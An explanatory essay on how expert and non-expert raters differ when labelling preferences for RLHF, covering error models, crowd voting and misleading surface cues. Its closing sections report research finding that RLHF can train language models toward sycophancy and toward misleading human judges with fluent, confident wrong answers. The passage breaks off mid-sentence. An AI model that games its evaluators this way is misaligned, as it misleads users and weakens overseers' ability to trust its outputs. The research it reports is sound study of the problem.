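# Expert and non-expert raters: how domain expertise affects preference labels on hard tasks

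## Preference labels, hard tasks and the people who rate them

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models collect thousands of these labels and train on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method relies on an observation in Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is plainly true of a poem or a holiday itinerary, but it may not be true of a diagnosis or a proof, at least if the rater has never studied medicine or mathematics. For such tasks, a developer can hire a specialist rater, chosen for training or professional experience in the subject, or a non-expert rater, who lacks such training and is often a crowdworker from an online platform. Developers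 moved toward specialists after 2023. What they gained depends on the task, how the right answer was established, and who the specialists are.

### From one choice to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model that has long been superseded, is still a convenient example because its makers described their procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers, which the team used to train a starting model. The model then produced several answers to a prompt, a contractor ranked them, and each pair in the ranking counted as one preference label.

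The team next trained a reward model, which outputs only a score for an answer, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Its training data covered about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. A contractor's mistake can therefore affect the scores of answers that no contractor read, because the reward model applies whatever pattern it learned from the labels to those answers too. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this process spreads mostly the judgment of their own labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

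The step from choices to scores usually relies on a formula that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give even odds. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73.

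Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The penalty for each label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B. A label that contradicts the model's prediction also changes the scores more than one that confirms it. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so if seven in ten raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer about 0.85 higher.

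Raters often do more than choose between two answers. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce these ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair may be wrong, but a model can still learn from the label if it correctly identifies the better one.

### When reading does not settle the choice

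For raters, a task is hard if an ordinary educated reader cannot reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one in the time allowed. A difficult sudoku is not hard in this sense, because although it takes an hour to solve, a rater can check the solution in a minute.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question of whether a continuous function must have a derivative at some point. The first is, "Yes. A continuous function has an unbroken graph. The graph may have corners, as |x| does at zero, but corners are isolated points, and between any two of them the curve is smooth and has a well-defined slope." The second is, "No. The Weierstrass function is continuous everywhere and differentiable nowhere." The second answer is correct. The first gives a correct example but reaches a false conclusion because it assumes that corners must be isolated, which sounds like common sense. A mathematician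 would recognize the Weierstrass function. A rater without that background would find nothing in either answer that exposes the error, and may prefer the first because it offers an explanation.

A rater could settle this case in a minute with a search engine, which is why the definition includes the time allowed. The rules raters work under also matter. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged raters to search the internet but forbade them to use language models when labelling *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. For *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a box to tick when they could not verify the key information in an answer. Failing to verify an answer can affect more than its correctness score. The *HelpSteer2* raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately, and the two scores had a correlation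 of 0.94. Both scores are the raters' own opinions, so a rater who is wrong about an answer's correctness very likely misjudges its helpfulness too.

### How anyone knows which answer was right

To count a rater's mistakes, a researcher needs a reference answer to treat as correct. This answer can come from several sources, some more reliable than others.

Code is usually checked by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with what it should be. A failure is strong evidence of a fault, provided the test is sound. A pass is weaker evidence that the code is good, because the test covers only the inputs someone thought to try and doesn't measure whether another programmer could maintain the code. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof against the rules of logic, comes closest to certainty. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the formal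 statement captures the question the prompt asked.

Outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a court accepted an argument, are a third source. They are facts, but they are noisy evidence about the quality of an answer, because sound advice can precede a bad result and nobody observes what the rejected advice would have led to.

Where none of this exists, researchers use a panel of experts. The panel's verdict is an opinion, though perhaps a very good one. Scoring specialist raters against a panel from their own profession also partly measures how similarly its members think, so a high score may partly reflect shared training.

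Researchers disagree about how far to trust such panels. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scores models against human experts' labels, which it treats as ground truth because crowdworkers might not label specialized material satisfactorily. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three co-authors, all communication scholars, each made 1,050 judgments about empathic conversations. They mostly agreed, but not always, and concluded that their own labels should not count as ground truth. Instead, they measured how close crowds and models came to the experts' level of agreement with one another.

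Researchers can measure rater error most reliably in mathematics and programming, where reference answers are firmest, but developers can also most easily do without raters in those fields. Lambert, for example, describes building labels automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Human labels matter most where answers can't be checked this way, and there the accuracy of a measured error rate depends on the judgment of the panel used to measure it.

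### Errors and agreement

A rater's error rate is the share of judgments that contradict the reference answer. When raters accept or reject single answers, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts, is often more informative. In a set of 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a rater who accepts everything has an error rate of 20%, and so does a rater who rejects all 20 wrong answers along with 20 right ones. But the first rater's false positive rate is 100%, and the second's is 0%. Training on the first rater's verdicts would reward every wrong answer, while training on the second's would reward none of them but would also fail to reward 20 right ones.

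Many studies have no reference answer and report inter-rater agreement, which is how far raters give the same judgment on the same items. Raw agreement flatters raters when one verdict dominates, so researchers usually correct for chance. The common correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two raters each accept 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Actual agreement of 90% then yields a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

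Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two lay raters who both wrongly choose the long answer about continuous functions agree perfectly on that item. This is a shared error, a mistake that many raters make on the same item for the same reason. Specialists make shared errors too, and James warns that a homogeneous group of experts can reach high agreement while amplifying a common bias.

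Data cleaning can also produce high agreement. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness, which penalizes large disagreements more, began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions, dropped raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar judgments per answer. Removing the samples that still showed wide disagreement raised it to 0.791. By then, the team had discarded about half of the original judgments. This probably removed many careless ratings, but discarding outliers would also remove the judgment of a lone expert who disagreed with the other raters.

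Low agreement does not prove that anyone erred. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined samples of disputed comparisons from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Outright errors in an answer played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. A rater who dislikes long answers can disagree with one who likes them without either being mistaken, which raises the question of what a label is for.

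### Who the raters are

The cheapest raters come from open crowdsourcing platforms, where anyone who meets basic requirements can take up tasks. The next tier is generalist contractors who pass a screening, like OpenAI's 40. HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 raters of this kind, all in the United States, whom NVIDIA engaged through the data-labeling company Scale AI. They had no expertise in programming, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts that contained code and told raters to skip any remaining task that required writing or understanding more than trivial code. As a result, a reward model can learn little about code from the dataset.

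The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, included those tasks again but changed the raters. Wang and colleagues required a degree in a relevant subject for science and mathematics prompts, work experience in software engineering for code prompts, and fluency in the language for prompts in other languages. Over 6,400 people took part across all categories, including the general one, which had no such requirement.

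Two ordinary crowdworkers and two "experts" judged each of the 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset. The dataset's makers recruited them all through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. *ResponseRank* (2025), a later study that trained reward models on the data, describes the experts as people with graduate degrees in the relevant domain. Zhang and colleagues say only that the makers asked about bachelor's and graduate degrees to determine expertise. One of these accounts gives the number of raters as 227 and the other as 189.

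Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two degree-holding experts who rated each MultiPref item disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of items. Across the whole dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements within a group. MultiPref has no reference answers, so these rates can't be used to tell which group was right.

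The pool of practicing professionals has the strictest entry requirements, but it is not clearly separate from the pool of degree-holders. For *ExpertQA* (2023), a collection of specialist questions and answers, researchers recruited 484 people on Prolific who had formal education in their field and had worked in it for at least three years. For its medical questions, *What if you said that differently?* (2023) required only a bachelor's degree and a job in the health-care or medicine sector, so a hospital accountant could have qualified. The communication scholars who judged empathic conversation were at the highly qualified end of the pool, and two of them were senior professors.

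"Expert" can mean anyone from a person with a relevant diploma to one with a long career, so a finding that experts did or did not outperform lay raters means little unless the study defines the term. Readers need to know at least the raters' field, qualifications and years of practice, and whether the questions fell within their specialty. A cardiologist judging an answer about skin disease has medical credentials, but their knowledge of the subject is closer to a well-informed amateur's.

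Published papers report details about raters unevenly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing. The papers gave some indication of rater expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but described raters' training for only 18.7% and their language proficiency for 24.0%. These figures are approximate, since the extracted details matched a human-made standard about as closely as human readers matched each other. Papers that used human judgments to evaluate models gave less detail than papers about building datasets.

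## What expertise changes in a single judgment, and why more votes may not replace it

A rater's qualifications affect a preference label only if they change which answer the rater picks. A specialist may notice an error that other readers miss, or may want different things from an answer. A toy model with illustrative numbers helps separate these two effects.

### One judgment

Take a pair in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong. The probability that a rater favors the correct one is

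P = Φ((a·k·C + b·S) / σ)

C is the actual gap in correctness, and k is the share of that gap the rater perceives, from 0 to 1. S is the gap in surface quality, meaning whatever a reader can appreciate without knowing the subject, and it is negative when the wrong answer looks better. The weights a and b are how much the rater cares about correctness and surface quality. σ is the amount of noise, such as haste or a misread line, that could make the same rater choose differently on another day. The surface term is realistic, since *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

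The function Φ (phi) turns the sum, x, into a probability. The rater forms an overall impression of how much better the correct answer is, noise pushes that impression up or down, and the rater picks the correct answer if the result is above zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability of a correct pick is Φ(x), the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. The Bradley–Terry formula also turns the sum into a probability, but with a slightly different curve.

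In this example, a, b, σ and C are 1 and S is −0.6, so the wrong answer reads noticeably better. A non-expert who perceives a fifth of the gap in correctness gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and a specialist who perceives nine-tenths of it gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The first two rows of the table give the resulting probabilities, and the others change one more thing at a time.

| Rater | k | a | b | σ | Chance of picking the correct answer |
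|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 34% |
| Specialist | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Specialist who cares twice as much about surface | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 38% |
| Non-expert with half the noise | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 21% |

The non-expert is less accurate than a coin flip, and being more careful lowers accuracy further, because with less noise the misleading surface features decide the choice more consistently. Only a higher k helps this rater see what is wrong.

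Raising k makes labels more accurate, while changing a and b makes them different and sometimes less accurate. The specialist in the third row, for example, saw the error and chose the polished answer anyway. If the two answers are equally correct, C is zero, k drops out of the formula, and only taste and noise remain. People still choose in such cases. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed votes from LMArena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. Over 1,000 of the prompts were plain greetings such as "hi there", and users picked a winner 79% of the time even though the answers often barely differed.

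A researcher can estimate only the product of a and k from choices alone. A rater who perceives the whole gap but gives correctness a weight of 0.2 picks the correct answer 34% of the time, the same as the non-expert in the first row. To tell these raters apart, a researcher has to ask another question, such as whether each answer is correct.

### What a majority vote removes

Non-expert labels are cheap, so a developer might buy several per item and keep the majority's choice. The mathematics behind this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of five raters will then be right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1% of the time. Under these assumptions, adding more raters brings the majority's error rate close to zero.

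When each rater is right less than 50% of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy. If raters err independently and each is right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 40.7% of the time and a majority of nine 37.9%. When individual accuracy is close to 50%, voting changes it little. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a study of face matching, found the biggest gains from crowds on items that individuals got right about 70% of the time.

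In the model, voting averages out σ and changes nothing else. Five non-experts who each have a 34% chance of being right become more consistent when they vote, but their majority is right only 23% of the time. Five specialists at 62% also become more consistent, and their majority is right 71% of the time.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The calculation for raters who are right 70% of the time assumed that every item was equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer is more persuasive. Their average accuracy is still 70%.

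| Votes per item | All items at 70% | Four-fifths at 80%, one-fifth at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80.0% |

In the mixed case, accuracy peaks just under 81% at 13 votes and then falls back to 80%, because adding votes makes the majority less likely to be right by chance on a hard item. By then, the majority is almost always right on easy items and almost always wrong on hard ones. No number of these raters could therefore replace a specialist who is right 85% of the time, although five to seven would be enough if their errors were independent.

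Shared errors also make unanimous labels less reliable. Five raters who all agree are wrong 1.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 11% of the time in the mixed case, because many of their unanimous verdicts come from the persuasive wrong answers. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels would therefore keep many of the shared errors.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give a general reason for such a ceiling. Condorcet's result treats each vote as a separate signal of the truth, as though each juror had found new evidence, but real jurors all see the same evidence. If an innocent person's hair has blown onto the crime scene, it misleads all of them, so their errors are correlated. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, even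 if every juror is fairly good at interpreting it. Raters who read the same two answers are in much the same position. Adding non-experts adds readings of the same text, whereas a specialist brings evidence that the text does not contain, such as prior knowledge of the Weierstrass function.

Pooling votes can still help. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the claim that huge groups are infallible, which they trace to unjustified premises. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) similarly predicts that in data labeling, individual noise dominates when there are few raters, while shared bias limits accuracy when there are many.

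*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measures how often people err on the same items in three large collections of human judgments. Three people were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as independence predicts when labeling images, and 2.7 times as often both when judging emotions in video clips and when forecasting events. The ratio in the mixed case above is 2.8, so that illustration is not extreme, though the ratio also depends on how often individuals err. Even among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three people were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with a predicted 0.15%.

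The forecasting data also give some evidence about where shared errors come from. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training. But a forecasting course is far less training than a medical degree, so specialists from one profession may still share errors. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Although the teams may not have been randomly assigned, this result is a reason to keep raters from seeing each other's labels.

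Another way to express the loss is to count effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

where n is the number of raters and r the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0, nine votes count as nine, and with r at 1 they count as one. In the mixed case r is 0.19, so nine votes are worth about 3.6 and an unlimited number about 5.3. Even that is generous, because five independent votes at 70% would beat the mixed pool's ceiling. For tasks about whether one short text follows from or best explains another, Kohli estimates that ten human raters supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

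### Why pooled non-experts matched experts in 2008

The classic evidence for pooling labels predates current language models. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) compared labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, with labels from experts on five language tasks. They collected ten independent worker labels for every item, paying under a cent per label.

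In one task, workers rated the emotions in 100 news headlines. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert. Averaging the ratings of about four workers was enough to equal one expert, though the number varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but for fear even ten fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.71 for an expert.

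The other tasks went at least as well. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, a vote of ten matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items in parts of the same dataset. Votes on which of two events came first matched the expert label 94% of the time. In the easiest task, workers decided which of three meanings the word "president" had in a passage. Their majority disagreed with the expert label in only one of 177 cases, by nine votes to one, and in that case the expert label was wrong.

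Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to be "natural and learnable" for non-experts. Any fluent reader can tell whether "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", because the two sentences contain everything needed. In terms of the model, k was already high, and workers differed from experts mostly because of noise, which voting removes. Snow and colleagues also simplified the event task. The original had fourteen possible relations between events, and they kept only the pairs that experts had labeled "strictly before" or "strictly after". This removed many of the cases on which careful readers might have made the same mistake.

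The comparison also favored the crowd because it set a pool of workers against one expert. A single expert is noisy too, and averaging would also have helped several experts. Reliance on one expert probably also explains why, in the same paper, a simple program trained on one worker label per headline did better on five of seven emotion measures than a program trained on one expert's labels. Snow and colleagues suggest that the expert's personal bias affected the whole training set, whereas the worker labels came from several people with different biases.

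Weighting each worker's votes by their performance on a small set of items with expert labels raised accuracy further, by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event task. Votes from a worker who guessed at random got no weight, and votes from a worker who was usually wrong counted against the label that worker chose. The method assumes that workers' errors are independent given the true label. It handles careless workers well, but it can't correct the label on an item that most of the good workers get wrong.

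Pooling labels still works on tasks of this kind. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers labeled hate speech on TikTok, and an expert who had not seen their labels then judged 120 of the same items. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The model would predict this higher agreement on unanimous items when readers can perceive most of what matters.

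### Pooling on harder items

Results became mixed as researchers moved to specialized material. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) found that experts had an advantage in labeling biomedical text, although an earlier study had found none. The paper suggests that the results differed because its experts held advanced medical degrees, while the earlier "experts" were medical students, and because its task was probably harder. Some earlier studies that found crowds and experts equivalent used tasks that a program could learn well from 300 examples.

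Skin lesion diagnosis provides a more direct test. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2020), a single non-expert was right 58.6% of the time. Groups of four reached 64.9% and groups of eight 68.5%, about the same as a single expert at 68.4%. So pooled non-experts can match an expert even on a specialist task, if they can see enough to be right more than half the time individually. But among confident raters, eight non-experts were less accurate than one expert, at 68.4% against 74.1%. The study stopped at eight votes, so a larger group might have narrowed that gap.

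Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, studied a similar task with seven types of lesion. The participants, more than half of them medical students, used a phone app that told them the right answer on most images. They averaged 42.7% accuracy, against 74.7% for dermatologists in earlier research. With seven options, a crowd can reach the right answer even when most of its members are wrong, as long as the wrong votes are spread across the other options. Here the wrong votes were partly clustered. Participants mistook ordinary moles for melanoma 13.8% of the time, but for a precancerous patch called actinic keratosis only 3.9% of the time. Hasan and colleagues also point out that many of the true diagnoses came from laboratory tests, and that the image sometimes doesn't contain enough information to reach them. Those images limit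 dermatologists' accuracy too.

A preference label has only one wrong choice, so wrong votes are less able to split among different answers. When raters use a scale, averaging their scores also doesn't remove a bias they share. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, crowdworkers consistently rated messages as more empathic than the experts did, and hiring more crowdworkers would only have measured that bias more precisely.

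Language models show the same limit on harder questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) sampled repeated answers from small models on 198 difficult science questions and found that majority voting made results worse on 56.6% of the questions for one model family and 65.7% for another.

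These models are imperfect stand-ins for people. Kohli found that nine models supplied only 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes on text tasks where ten humans supplied 4.0 to 5.8, so human pools should lose less to shared errors. One of Kohli's attempts to improve the models' votes estimated each model's reliability from its agreement with the others. This method can overrate models that make the same errors, and on one dataset it scored 70.7%, below the 72.0% of a plain vote.

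Selecting raters by measured skill is more promising. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* opened its labeling contests to the general public but kept only the opinions of high scorers. The remaining crowd did as well as individual credentialed experts, and sometimes better. Filtering works by raising k, since it selects people who can see what the task requires, whether or not they have credentials. But measuring that ability requires items with trustworthy reference answers, which a specialist often has to supply on hard tasks.

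## How fluent and confident wrong answers mislead raters

The toy model treated surface quality, S, as a fixed property of each pair of answers, but S changes during training. A rater who cannot check a claim has to judge by cues such as the answer's length, tone, layout or the evidence it appears to cite. The reward model learns which of these cues go with winning answers. The language model then produces more of them, in wrong answers as well as right ones, so the next rater sees wrong answers that look better than before.

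A modest lean in the labels can become a strong one in the trained model. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, and the symbol β stands for the strength of that penalty. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, the chance of the model giving a particular answer is proportional to

(chance before training) × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's score from the reward model. Take the non-expert in the toy model, who picks the correct answer 34% of the time. The best-fitting scores put the wrong answer 0.66 higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives the wrong one 66% of the time, as often as the rater chose it. If β is 0.2, it gives the wrong one about 96% of the time. The specialist who is right 62% of the time would, at the same β, produce a model that is right about 92% of the time. With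 a weak penalty, it matters far more which side of 50% the raters fall on than how far from it they are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions for the same chain, from preference data through a tilted reward to changed behavior, in the case of models that agree uncritically with users.

### The cues that stand in for correctness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what determines a single quality score. One group of crowdworkers marked model answers for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The tasks were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

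The crowdworkers also had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but that didn't make their statements any less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. They had probably decided that the answer was bad and then found fault with all of it.

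In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or unsure of the topic. Since this could also change how many mistakes the models made, the three researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves and used their own verdicts as the reference. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The reference is not strong, because the researchers had proposed the hypothesis and were not specialists in the topics. Even so, the crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, which is hard to explain by a difference in strictness alone.

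Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't establish that raters rewarded the tone, since good answers may sound more assertive. The evidence on length is less ambiguous. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions in which longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

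Apparent evidence can also mislead raters. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models that could search the web. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers that cited more sources. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant citations had one of 0.273, so irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning. These are correlations, and a model that cites many pages may be better in other ways, but users do not seem to have penalized irrelevant citations.

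Researchers judging scientific answers behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who had access to the cited sources. They preferred answers with fewer citations but liked them spread across more sources, and they had no significant preference for longer answers. A smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with or working toward PhDs gave the same result for citations. The researchers' training may not explain why they differed from the earlier raters, because they also judged different questions and answers, and a researcher choosing between literature summaries may have more reason to open the sources than someone asking about a football match.

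### Long and false against short and true

In most data of this kind, nobody knows which answers were wrong, but Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves. They had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some contained the language mistakes of an English learner. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The major errors were obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a combination of flute-playing and yoga called "Floga".

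Wu and Aji hired 377 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the versions, and 20 "experts" to judge a sample of 200 comparisons. The experts held at least a master's degree, in any subject, from an English-speaking country. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. The table converts some of the ratings into the share of comparisons that the correct answer should win, counting a tie as half a win.

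| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer against long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Short correct answer against short answer with major errors, judged on accuracy alone | 51% | 81% |

The second row shows the effect of length most clearly. Crowdworkers rated a long answer full of major errors above a short correct one (1025 Elo points to 970), while experts rated the long answer far below the short one (892 to 1029).

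The last row helps explain why crowdworkers picked the long false answer. They mostly had not noticed its errors, rather than noticing them and valuing the extra detail more. To tell these explanations apart, Wu and Aji ran a second round in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, crowdworkers gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short correct answers 963, which is practically a tie.

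The experts missed errors too. They rated a long answer with one minor error, typically an invented name or a wrong number, at 1137, barely below the 1162 of a fully correct one. Even a reader with a master's degree in another subject can't find that kind of error without looking up the name or number.

These results don't measure subject knowledge. Wu and Aji deliberately left out questions that required specialist skills, and raters didn't need special training to doubt the coffee advice. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowdworkers' interface only made them wait 20 seconds, so some of the gap is probably due to care rather than expertise. On a hard task, a careful non-expert would still have to rely on cues such as fluency and confidence.

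### Errors that laypeople caught

Lay readers can still catch some wrong answers, though. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge whether 15 chatbot answers were accurate. The answers covered chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and fever in a child. Ten were accurate and five were not. Participants could also choose a neutral response for each answer.

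| Inaccurate advice about | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |

Across the five wrong answers, participants rejected the advice 58% of the time and accepted it 23% of the time. The answer they rejected most often was that heartburn is never dangerous and can be ignored, which conflicts with what many people already know. The one they accepted most often was that a headache with disturbed vision was probably due to eye strain or dehydration, and that the user should rest and drink water. A sensible friend might give the same advice, and rejecting it requires knowing what else the symptoms can mean.

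Tone mattered less than the title suggests. Of the wrong answers, participants most often accepted the two written in tentative language, on chest pain and headache. Their ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded also followed accuracy more closely than wording. On a seven-point scale, the three inaccurate answers written confidently scored about 4.0, while the five accurate answers written tentatively scored between 4.9 and 5.7. This resembles Hosking and colleagues' result with the misplaced answers, where one impression affected a judgment about something else, but here participants' impression of the content seems to have affected how they perceived the tone.

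Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to nearly 90% for answers without one.

The survey can't isolate the effect of tone, because the wrong answers in each tone were about different illnesses. All participants saw the answers in the same order, so they may have grown warier as they went on. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without having a clinician check it, so the results don't show how far lay trust departed from physicians' judgments. The results do suggest that the mechanism is limited, because readers rely on cues when they have no relevant knowledge, and many readers have some knowledge of everyday health questions.

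### From labels to rewards

A reward model can rely on a cue more than the raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added cues such as jargon, vagueness or extra structure to answers, and compared how often people and four reward models preferred the altered version. The reward models' training data included HelpSteer2. The models preferred jargon and vague statements considerably more often than people did, but their preference for structure was closer to that of people.

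A developer may not notice the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models of up to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal fell by half only after between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupted, so the method tolerates a good deal of error. But the usual measure of a reward model, how often it picks the preferred answer in a pair, hardly changed. This measure has another weakness when raters share a mistake, because if the test labels come from the same kind of rater, a reward model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

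Early evidence suggests that RLHF may train language models to produce the cues that mislead raters. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same level of perceived quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers called this finding preliminary because the models also differed in size, data and maker.

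### Training a model against fallible judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on rewards that tracked correctness imperfectly, and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after this training.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Each question had two options, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The reference answer came from three to five people who had read without a time limit. The judges were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary speed. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50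 for a wrong one.

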